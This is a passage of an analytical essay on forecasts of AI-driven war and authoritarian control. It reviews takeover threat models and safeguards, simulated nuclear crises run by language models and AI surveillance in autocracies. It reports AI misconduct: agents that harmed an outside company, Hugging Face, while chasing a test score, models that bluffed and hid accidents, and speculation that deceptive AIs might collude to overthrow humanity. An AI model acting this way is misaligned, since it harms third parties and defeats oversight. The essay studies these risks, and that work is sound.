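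Buterin thinks a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position from starting such a war, though he does not claim that people would win it cleanly. This deterrence works only if Consensus-1 does not control all the local forces that provide physical security, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and does not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He is unusually optimistic about defending against hacking, because developers with the same AI tools as the attackers could find the flaws in their software before releasing it. He wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and protects them from manipulation.

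Buterin's argument also applies to total surveillance. Bostrom's case for watching everyone assumes that nothing less drastic would stop a determined attacker. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", since people who are harder to harm have less need of a state that watches everyone. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (2026), he discusses "sanctuary technology", which provides safety without taking away individual freedom. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that protection is preferable but doubts that it is always possible. He points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't give everyone body armour.

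Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, thinks computing power and weapons will be too unequally distributed for Buterin's plan to work. He expects the leading AI companies to merge with their competitors or crush them, and thinks that defenders whose AI was six months behind would probably lose. Protecting a country's power grid from hackers would not be enough. France, for example, would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built in both the United States and China. Citizens facing their own government are in a weaker position than France, because the AI on their phones can warn them about false messages but cannot stop the police from coming to their homes.

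Tom Davidson, another AI forecaster, replied to Kokotajlo that six months may matter little, since building physical infrastructure, including whatever an AI needed for a takeover, would take years. The importance of a lead also depends on whether AI progress accelerates. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin himself explained that steady exponential growth preserves the ratio between two sides' strength, whereas faster-than-exponential growth widens it. If one side is six months ahead and AI doubles in strength every six months, the leader is always twice as strong. But if each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the leader can go from twice as strong to more than four times as strong in under five months.

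For now, the gaps look small. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May 2026 that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best ones. This supports Buterin's view, although someone who copies a model does not get the data centres needed to run a million copies of it.

The hope that defenders will keep up fits badly with the claim that institutions change slowly. If hospitals and town halls take decades to adopt useful technology, they may take as long to install Buterin's filters and sensors, and attackers won't wait for them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and want governments to invest in protecting them. But the fact that someone could build a defence is weak evidence that anyone will pay for it in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent forecaster of AI catastrophe, asked in the discussion with Kokotajlo why, before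 chatbots began encouraging delusions, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of them.

The best way to settle this dispute would be to measure how far the leading developer is ahead of its rivals once AI does most AI research. If the lead stays at a few months, Buterin's balance of power is plausible. If it widens, he would have to agree with Kokotajlo, because he says that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead.

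### Whether machines need motives

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Humans have both because of how they evolved, but a machine does not share that history and can be intelligent without coveting territory or fearing death.

The usual argument is that an AI might seek power as a means to some other goal. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no organisation would give so much responsibility to a system that had not already proved reliable in smaller jobs. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" stole them from the shop, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A deceptive system might behave well only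 until it had enough power to act otherwise. They regard such deception as an engineering problem and say that AI can also help to detect it. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI acts against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is.

The forecasters can accept LeCun's point about motives and still expect AI systems to fight, because conflicting instructions from their owners would be enough, as Hammond and colleagues stressed. A homing missile, for example, attacks its target without wanting to win a war. LeCun's point therefore counts only against forecasts in which AI systems fight for their own ends.

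Even there, the intrusion at Hugging Face weakens the argument. OpenAI's agents harmed an outside company while trying to score well on a test, which can be explained without supposing that they wanted power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect testing to expose dangerous behaviour before anyone relies on a system, and in a sense it did, but the test itself gave the agents a way to reach real organisations.

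The two camps agree on this subject more than they used to. In their joint statement, Kapoor and colleagues agree that developers have not solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave according to people's values and expectations, and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often miss. They still disagree about other safeguards, such as restricting what a system can access and monitoring what it does. Narayanan and Kapoor think these safeguards can keep AI under control, while *AI 2027* predicts that the safeguards will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

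Misaligned AI systems might also prefer cooperation to war. Lukas Finnveden told Kokotajlo and Davidson that such systems might work together to overthrow humanity and "divide the spoils". Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't make a deal with people and betray the others. If Finnveden is right, AI systems would be more dangerous to people and less likely to fight one another.

Researchers could test the claim about motives by giving agents tasks in which gaining resources or resisting shutdown brings no benefit, and checking whether the agents do either anyway. If they never did, LeCun and Zador's argument would look much stronger, but owners could still order their agents to attack.

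### Whether politics decides

Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology's properties determine its effects on society. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) similarly criticise writers who assume advanced AI will dissolve human institutions. Such writing can overlook laws, for example. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, noted in Persuasion that the US government normally needs a warrant to wiretap an American's phone, a rule that a legislature could change but that improvements in AI do not.

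This argument mostly makes the forecasts conditional on political choices. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, an 80 per cent chance that governments would use the technology gave a total of about 7 per cent. Someone who trusts political restraint might put that chance at 30 per cent, which would reduce the total to under 3 per cent. Someone who expects voters and governments to choose badly might put it above 80 per cent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that human choices could produce radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*, and they call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction".

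It does contradict a forecast that says no choice could prevent the outcome. The best argument for such a forecast is that competition leaves governments little freedom. Each might prefer restraint but fear that its rival will cheat, which is the commitment problem again. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that countries have no straightforward reason to compete by neglecting safety, because accidents mainly hurt the country that allows them. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but had no equivalent race for nuclear power. But they exclude military AI from their analysis, so this answer does not apply to flash wars or preventive attacks.

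*AI as Normal Technology* is hardly sceptical about surveillance. It argues that if AI is normal technology, mass surveillance, democratic backsliding and support for authoritarian rule become far more important than the catastrophes described in *AI 2027*. It doubts that these harms would be existential, so it disagrees with the control forecast mainly about how bad and how permanent the result would be. Political choice is also less reassuring once a dictator is in power, since most people may no longer have a say.

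Comparing governments that have similar technology would help show how much politics matters. Countries with the same cameras and software should keep using them very differently if laws and elections are decisive, and should become more alike in their practices if the technology is. For war, the equivalent test is whether governments keep their limits on autonomous weapons during a crisis, when a rival appears to be abandoning its own.

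### Where the three positions part

| Disputed assumption | Conflict position | Control position | Sceptics | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armies and police adopt AI quickly | Yes, because rivals force the pace | Yes, because rulers gain from it | Often no, because high-stakes uses spread slowly | Time from a new capability to its routine use |
| A lead in AI grows | Yes, in forecasts of preventive war | Yes, in forecasts of world conquest; a single state needs only a lead over its citizens | No, because rivals and the public catch up | Months between the best models and the next best, especially once AI does most AI research |
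| Attack beats defence | Often, especially in cyberspace | Yes, for a state acting against its citizens | Not for long, if defenders have similar tools | Whether defenders repair flaws before attackers use them |
| AI causes serious harm without orders to do so | Needed only where AI systems fight for their own ends | Not needed; the ruler needs obedient AI | Unlikely if people test and restrict it | Experiments with agents, and investigations of real incidents |
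| AI can replace people who might refuse orders | Makes accidental escalation more likely | Essential for lasting control | Doubtful, because people will keep control of important decisions | How many people a military or police operation still needs |
| Political limits hold under pressure | No, if neither side trusts the other | No, once a ruler controls courts and elections | Yes, if governments choose to maintain them | Compliance with laws and treaties during crises, and differences between countries with similar technology |

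## Whether AI models escalate in simulated crises

The most direct evidence on whether AI would escalate a crisis comes from war games in which language models play governments. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation, a single model played eight invented nations with different histories and aims. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a second model described the consequences. Some simulations started calm, and others started with an invasion or a cyberattack.

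All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict. The nations tended to arm against one another, although the same model played them all. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers, according to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). GPT-4-Base, which escalated most, had not had the extra training that companies use to make their products less harmful, so its behavior is weak evidence about the models people use.

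*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. Models and experts agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion among the players or just state what the team would do, even though the crisis was the same.

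### Payne's nuclear tournament

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another. In each game, two players acted as the leaders of nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

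On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, sent a public signal and chose a private action. The signal and the action could differ, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne scored these options from −95 to 1,000, but the models were given only verbal descriptions. Any nuclear option, even an alert, carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that made the action one to three steps more violent. Only the side that had the accident was told that the change was accidental.

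Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games (20 of the 21). In his game, tactical use begins with a strike on a military target. In 76 per cent of games (16), at least one side reached the level of strategic threats, such as a threat to destroy major cities. Both sides also made at least a nuclear signal in 95 per cent of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the 95 per cent figure for signalling in its headline and for tactical use in a quotation from Payne, and both uses match his results.

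The figure for tactical use may be somewhat too high. Payne counts every action that scores 450 or more, and that range includes two strategic threats, at 850 and 950, in which nobody fires a weapon. He mentions three cases of such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If these came from three different games and neither side used one later in any of them, the true figure would be 17 games, or 81 per cent, which is still very high. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, happening three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level but an accident escalated it to all-out war.

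No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing, even the mildest, which was a symbolic gesture. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which happened 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of decisions. Losing models sometimes reduced their violence but never offered the other side anything. Nuclear strikes did not make opponents give way either. Payne could observe the response to 28 actions at 450 or above, and the opponent de-escalated after only four.

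The models also misled each other, as bargaining theory suggests players will when they can gain by hiding their resolve. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but in the middle range, 70 per cent of its actions were more violent than it had signalled. Accidents occurred in 18 games. Payne prompted the models to consider telling their opponent about an accident, but none did, and opponents mistook the accidents for deliberate aggression.

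A model may escalate even against a copy of itself. In the game between two copies of Claude, one ordered multiple nuclear strikes on the fifth turn, and the game was over by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The Claude game gives more reason to doubt that the agents in the Hugging Face attack would have cooperated if they had been rivals.

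### The effect of a deadline

In nine of Payne's games, the only limit given to the models was a maximum of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. Its record against the other models improved from no wins in four games to six wins in eight. In one game it was behind on the last turn, wrote in its reasoning that "there is no future turn to recover", ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

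The games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. In one, the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear attack, and in another, defeat meant the end of the model's government. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the scenario.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) isolated the effect of knowing when a game will end, using a much simpler game. Two models repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ends the game. A model does best by attacking while the other does nothing, and second best if both hold back. When the models did not know how many rounds there would be, 65 per cent of games ended in an attack. When they knew there would be exactly ten, all of them did. In the last round, neither side has later rounds to protect, so both expect an attack. That removes the reason for restraint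 in the round before, and so on back to the first. When the number of rounds was unknown but the models could exchange non-binding messages, the share fell from 65 to 42.5 per cent.

Chupilkin's result makes Payne's deadline effect more believable. It also shows a limit of both experiments, because relations between states rarely end on a fixed date, and a government that survives a crisis has to deal with its neighbours afterwards.

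### What models recommend when asked once

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) used separate questions instead of a game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about whether to escalate a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision, and in some versions added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

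For each crisis, a model had to recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. No model recommended using nuclear force in more than about 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did.

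The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Across all models, they recommended a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States in the same situations. This difference does not necessarily reflect prejudice, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the models sometimes referred to them.

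### How 2 per cent and 95 per cent can both be right

Much of the gap between the two studies arises because Jensen and colleagues' percentages are shares of single answers, whereas Payne's are shares of whole games, in which either side can use a nuclear weapon on any turn. His games averaged about 15.7 turns (329 in total), or about 31 decisions for the two sides together. If each decision independently carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). For 95 per cent of games to include it, the chance per decision would have to be about 9 per cent.

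Payne's own counts allow a rough check. The models made about 658 choices. They chose a level of 450 or above 28 times with at least one turn still to come, and at most 42 times on the last turns of the games, since each game has two final choices. The real rate was therefore between 4 and 11 per cent of decisions, and some of those were threats. This is well above the benchmark's figure for nuclear use, but the two studies are much closer than their headlines suggest. (Decisions in a game are not really independent, because one strike can provoke another. Such clustering would leave more games with no strike at all, so the 47 per cent is only a guide.)

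The remaining difference must come from the models, the scenarios, the rules or the effect of playing many turns against an opponent. Different models cannot be the whole explanation, because both studies tested GPT-5.2. In a third study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5.2, for one decision in the final round of a game whose earlier rounds were already fixed. In this game, only the model's side has nuclear weapons, the enemy cannot retaliate, and a launch wins immediately.

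| Situation facing GPT-5.2 | How often it chose or reached nuclear use |
|---|---|
| A benchmark question with no game to win | At most about 2% of escalation answers |
| A tournament game without a deadline | 1 game in 6 |
| A tournament game with a deadline | 8 games in 8 |
| A single decision in which launching is certain to win | 93–100% of runs |

The rows use different units, and the two for the tournament rely on Payne's broad definition of tactical use. Even so, the same model's rate ranges from near zero to near 100 per cent. In the last row, rules that set no penalty for launching and made victory the only aim were enough to produce a high rate without repeated play. But they were not enough for every model. Claude Opus 4.6, asked in English, launched in 90 per cent of runs when it would otherwise lose, but never when the two sides were level or it was already winning.

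Payne's rules were less extreme, but they also favoured escalation. The side that took the more violent action gained territory in proportion to how much more violent it was, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Fighting weakened both armies, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. A strategic threat earned much less territory until someone had used a nuclear weapon, so the scoring favoured a player who used one first. A concession usually gave the opponent territory and earned nothing in return. These rules make the absence of concessions much less surprising, though Payne finds it puzzling and somewhat alarming.

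The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In the one about an enemy first strike, the models were told that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Payne also found the reasoning behind preventive war in every game about a rising and a declining power. Some of this reasoning may repeat the prompt, since Claude explained one such choice by citing an instruction that "this opportunity may not come again". The finding may therefore be weaker support for the theory of commitment problems than it appears.

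Other experiments also found that wording matters, but the size of the effect varied widely. In the benchmark, sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by at most 8 percentage points, and for several models hardly at all. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played 3,604 games about American pressure to acquire Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility, and prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought them back close to the original level. Touchent found that the language can matter too. When it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones.

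Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Payne's tournament. The most useful one would keep the same models and remove the reward for violence. If tactical nuclear use stayed near 95 per cent, the models themselves would be the likely cause. The present results come from only 21 games and seven scenarios, too few to establish whether the models or the reward caused the escalation.

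### From the game to a real crisis

Human players may take risks in a war game that they would avoid in office, because nobody dies in the game. This concern is weaker for language models, which would have nothing at stake in a real crisis either. It matters more whether models behave differently when a situation appears to be a game. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences, without mentioning a simulation, and the models still escalated. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about launching. Some of the high launch rates may therefore depend on this framing, and an official who asked directly might get no recommendation.

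It is also hard to call a rate of escalation high without knowing what people would do under the same rules. Lamparth and colleagues used human players, but their game had no nuclear weapons. Payne used no human players, and neither did Jensen and colleagues, who point out that experts disagree so much that a fair comparison would need a wide range of them. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier research, done without language models, in which war games with heavy computer automation led to nuclear use more often. The format may therefore encourage escalation whoever is playing. If generals and diplomats also crossed the nuclear threshold in most of Payne's games, the 95 per cent figure would mainly be a result of how he designed the game.

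The largest difference between these experiments and the real world is that people control real nuclear launches. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that they will keep people in control. Payne himself writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. These statements make a nuclear war started by a chatbot very unlikely for now, but they do not cover conventional weapons or cyberattacks, where a flash war could begin.

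A model's advice can still shape a person's decision. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials overwhelmed by information may come to rely on a model and carry out its proposals with little thought. The officers who sometimes rushed through the names Lavender produced also had formal control. When a model only advises, the benchmark's figures on threats are more worrying than its figures on use, because a government would almost certainly reject a recommendation to launch but might well accept one to threaten. The opponent would then have to decide how seriously to take the threat. Jensen and colleagues add that tools that readily suggest nuclear threats could help normalize them.

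Inconsistent answers are a separate problem for anyone who relies on this advice. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an official who asks the same question five times has about a two-in-three chance of getting that recommendation at least once, and could show a superior only that answer. Inconsistency might also protect people, since staff who noticed it would probably trust the model less.

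The people who set up such a tool can make it more cautious. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. An instruction to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent. Reducing the randomness of the model's output cut it by up to 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model and ten runs of each version are weak evidence for that conclusion. They also could not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims. The Greenland games suggest that a leader who wants a tougher adviser can change the instructions just as easily.

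None of these experiments tests how a person decides after receiving the advice. Jensen and colleagues list this as a subject for future research. A direct test would have two groups of officers play the same crisis, one with an AI adviser and one without, and compare how often each group threatens or uses force. The group without the adviser would also provide the human baseline that Payne's tournament and the benchmark lack.

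## Whether surveillance keeps governments in power

The prediction that AI will give governments lasting control assumes that surveillance is enough to prevent their overthrow. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) doubt this in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. They accept that AI can make repression cheaper and faster, at least in the short run, but argue that no system can pick future opponents out of a whole population without errors that weaken the ruler, and that better AI will not solve the problem.

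### Why every threshold has a cost

Someone has to set the threshold for how suspicious a person must look before a surveillance system flags them. If the threshold is low, the police catch more opponents but also punish more harmless people, who may then turn against the government. With a higher threshold, they punish fewer harmless people but miss more opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma" and give three reasons why it will persist.

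The main reason is that serious opponents are rare, which creates the base-rate problem described earlier. If ten people in a million are real threats, a test that is 99 per cent accurate for both threats and harmless people will flag about ten threats and 10,000 harmless people, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct.

People also adapt once they know that the police look for certain words or movements. They use coded language or leave their phones at home, and a model trained on last year's behaviour then predicts poorly. Finally, officials distort the data. They have reason to hide trouble if their careers depend on calm districts, or to exaggerate it if they want to look vigilant. Companies that sell surveillance systems may also overstate how well they work.

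The conclusion follows only if false flags do the ruler serious harm, which depends on how the police respond to them. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) cites an estimate that East Germany had one spy for every 66 citizens. At that ratio, a population of one million would include about 15,000 spies, enough to investigate all 10,000 flags. A short visit from the police would also anger people less than a prison sentence. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that citizens learn from false flags that obedience does not guarantee safety. In the example, though, obedience still greatly lowers the chance of being flagged, because the test flags 99 per cent of threats and only 1 per cent of harmless people.

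### What a second and a third check would do

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change "this arithmetic of rare events". That is true of a single test with a fixed error rate, but a government can test people more than once. Suppose the police give everyone on the first list a second, equally accurate test whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. It clears 99 per cent of the harmless people on the list, leaving about 100 false flags. A third such test leaves about one. The three tests together still find 9.7 of the ten threats on average, so about nine in ten of the remaining flags are correct.

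More computing could make it practical to check surveillance alerts. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that alerts pile up faster than human analysts can deal with them. Software that could read and assess people's messages would remove much of this backlog, and it would have to assess only those people already flagged by a test that uses less computing.

The rarity of opponents is therefore not enough to support the argument, but the argument would work if different tests tended to make the same mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 of the million people, such as journalists who often talk to dissidents, are harmless but look dangerous on every test, and that the other false flags are random.

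| Tests that must all flag a person | Real threats found | False flags if errors are independent | False flags if 1,000 harmless people look dangerous on every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 100 | About 1,080 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 1 | About 1,000 |

In the last column, extra tests soon stop helping, and after the third test 99 of every 100 flags are still wrong. Tests can likewise miss the same threats, since a careful plotter who keeps everything off the phone may pass all of them. The argument would also hold if people adapted fast enough to keep every test inaccurate.

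### Evidence for shared errors and adaptation

AI models do share errors, although the best evidence comes from outside police work. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The errors of the larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. Asking a second chatbot to confirm the first one's suspicion is therefore far from an independent check. The same is true of asking a human officer who sees only what the software provides.

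How much the errors overlap probably depends on what the police want to know. A face match can fail because two people look alike, and a phone's location can mislead because someone borrowed the phone. These errors are mostly unrelated, so the two checks together can show fairly reliably who was at a meeting, but they are much less useful for showing why someone was there. If a plumber repairs a dissident's sink, cameras, phone records and payment data will all correctly place the plumber in the dissident's home. Repeated checks should therefore work well for identifying people but poorly for judging their intentions, which police must do to predict who will become an opponent.

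Nobody outside these governments can measure the overlap in real systems. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examined six AI systems in six countries, including China, Russia and the United States, and found little public information about how operators had tested most of them.

Adaptation to surveillance is easier to observe. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and Chinese protesters in 2022 held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no words to censor. But people who leave their phones at home cannot use them to organise a crowd, and a government may be content if its opponents stay hidden and isolated. A sudden absence of data can also look suspicious. Adaptation is therefore a good reason to doubt that surveillance will detect every small conspiracy, but a weaker reason to expect mass protest.

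Local officials' misuse of China's health codes, discussed below, supports the claim that officials distort data. But surveillance can also help a ruler check on officials. Frantz and colleagues cite research showing that the Chinese authorities often leave online complaints about local corruption uncensored to learn how local officials are performing.

### Finding, tracking and frightening opponents

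The false-positive argument applies to the search for unknown dissidents, but it has little force when the police already have a name. China's Golden Shield, a national police surveillance programme, includes a list of people whom the authorities consider a risk to stability. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) reports that when a petitioner on the list books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. This requires no prediction, because the system only has to match the name on the ticket to the list.

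Sania and colleagues report that by 2022 police had detained 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests after the metro's facial recognition system, Sfera, identified them. Many previous protesters also said that police arrested them before large holidays. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at this kind of identification. A government that can detain every organiser it knows of before a protest may not need to find the others.

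Surveillance can also work through fear, in which case what people believe about the cameras matters more than what the cameras can do. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is looking. They argue that the bluff is fragile because people who only pretend to be loyal make the government look safer than it is, and visible failures of the system can turn their fear into anger.

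Recent research gives this some support. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue from Chinese evidence that monitoring makes people follow everyday rules, partly because they watch themselves and one another. The effect weakens as people get used to being monitored and reassess the risk of disobeying. In the theoretical model in Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent*, citizens expect a well-informed government to repress more, which frightens them. But they also learn something from surveillance about how good life under that government is, and if they have access to public information, this can give them an opportunity to coordinate their dissent. The model shows that surveillance could backfire, but it doesn't estimate how often that happens.

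### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether AI surveillance reduces unrest. It combines 9,267 reports of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records, including 28,023 contracts between facial recognition companies and police or other public security agencies. These agencies bought more facial recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area. Because unrest was one reason for buying it, a simple comparison of places with and without the technology would be misleading.

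The study avoided this problem by using the weather. When unrest is breaking out elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether it also breaks out in a particular place. The researchers estimated how strongly such weather raised unrest, then compared this effect between places whose police had already bought a lot of facial recognition and places whose police had bought little.

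In a place with an average amount of police AI, an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) in weather that favors unrest was associated with 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI, the figure was 0.69, about a quarter lower. Buying AI and high-resolution cameras together reduced the effect of weather on unrest by at least half, while the cameras alone had no detectable effect. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no clear effect either, which makes it less likely that the results simply reflect better-run local governments.

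This evidence has several limitations. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats. The police chose where to buy AI, so other features of those places might explain part of the difference. In some versions of the analysis, the main result is barely statistically significant, even at a lenient threshold. The data end in 2020, before the nationwide protests of 2022.

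A government that faces less local unrest does not necessarily last longer. Beraja and colleagues say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. Their results are also compatible with much of what Anastasopoulos and Lian argue. Facial recognition identifies people, and it could reduce unrest by helping the police track known people or by frightening others, without predicting who will become an opponent.

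### Arrests after the cameras arrived

Xu studied what Chinese local governments did with better information. His theory is that a dictator who cannot tell radicals from moderates has to buy support from everyone, for example through welfare spending, but one who can will arrest the radicals and spend less on the rest. He tested this by comparing changes in counties that completed parts of the Golden Shield early with changes in counties that had not yet completed them.

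The programme's first phase built population databases and systems for tracking identity cards. Counties that had these systems by 2005 then spent between 3.6 and 11.6 per cent more on public security than other counties, depending on the statistical method. The next phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts. The pilot areas each recorded, on average, about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other areas. The average for all counties was 0.13, and Xu describes the difference as almost a doubling. Welfare and other public services declined after the surveillance systems arrived, as his theory predicts.

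The average is low because the prisoner data contain only 4,531 detentions over 12 years, and an unknown number of cases are missing. An arrest also does not show that the police had found a real threat, so Xu's results cannot establish how accurate the surveillance was.

By 2017 the pilot counties no longer had more political prisoners than the others. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, which would support the control forecast, or that citizens may have learned to hide, which would support the sceptics. He could not test either explanation. The other counties may also have installed similar cameras by then.

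### Whether digital dictatorships last longer

Frantz and colleagues compared dictatorships around the world from 2001 to 2017. They combined experts' ratings of six practices into an index of digital repression, then examined whether changes in a country's score were followed by changes in protest and other outcomes. Higher scores were associated with a lower risk of protest and with more torture and imprisonment. The increase in torture and imprisonment suggests that governments use surveillance to direct violence rather than replace it.

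Fewer protests could matter a great deal to a regime. Of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, coups ended about a third and protests ended 16 per cent. Between 2001 and 2017, coups ended only about 9 per cent and protests ended 23 per cent. Svolik found that insiders have removed most individual dictators, but in the later period mass protest was a greater danger than coups to the regimes themselves.

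The evidence that digital repression helps regimes survive is much weaker. Frantz and colleagues found that it went with longer-lasting regimes, but the relationship was small and statistically insignificant, so it could be due to chance. The study could also have missed a real effect, because it covered only 17 years and regimes rarely fall. *The Digital Dictators*, a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article by the same three political scientists, reported that 37 of 91 dictatorships had collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and that the survivors had used more digital repression on average. This is weak evidence that the repression saved them, since rich and well-organised governments may both last longer and buy more technology.

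The index is also an imperfect measure of surveillance. Only one of its six parts concerns monitoring, and that part covers social media. The others concern censorship, internet shutdowns and state-controlled alternatives to social media. Causes are also hard to separate in Cambodia, which Frantz and colleagues use as an illustration. Protests there fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017 after the government tightened its control of the internet, but it had also used brute force against protesters.

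### East Germany in 1989

Individual cases can show how surveillance and force worked together, but they are a biased sample, because uprisings that surveillance prevented leave little trace, while those it failed to prevent are well known.

The East German secret police, the Stasi, knew its opponents well. In June 1989 it reported about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members, in a country of over 16 million people. Later that year it also reported growing discontent, even among members of the ruling party. On 9 October around 70,000 people marched in Leipzig. Most of them had probably not been planning to overthrow anyone a few months earlier, so informers had little to discover.

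The authorities had thousands of armed police, soldiers and militiamen ready in Leipzig, but local leaders held them back. Two days earlier, police had beaten and arrested demonstrators in East Berlin without ending the protests. The Soviet Union, whose tanks had crushed an East German uprising in 1953, kept its troops in their barracks. The Berlin Wall opened a month after the Leipzig march. Surveillance had helped keep organised opposition small for decades, but once the crowds were on the streets, only large-scale force could have stopped them, and nobody in charge was willing to use it.

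The Stasi worked largely with paper files and human informers. Someone who expects AI to bring lasting control can argue that AI could have examined everyone's conversations, which might have allowed the government to act sooner. But the government already knew who its organised opponents were and that discontent was growing, so it is doubtful that a lack of information brought it down.

The informers did cause serious harm that outlasted the East German government. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, compared neighbouring counties on either side of East German district borders, because Stasi offices in different districts had recruited informers at different rates. For years after reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted one another and public institutions less, earned less and had a higher risk of unemployment.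 The study cannot show whether the informers prolonged the regime, because the regime ended in every county at once.

### Xinjiang

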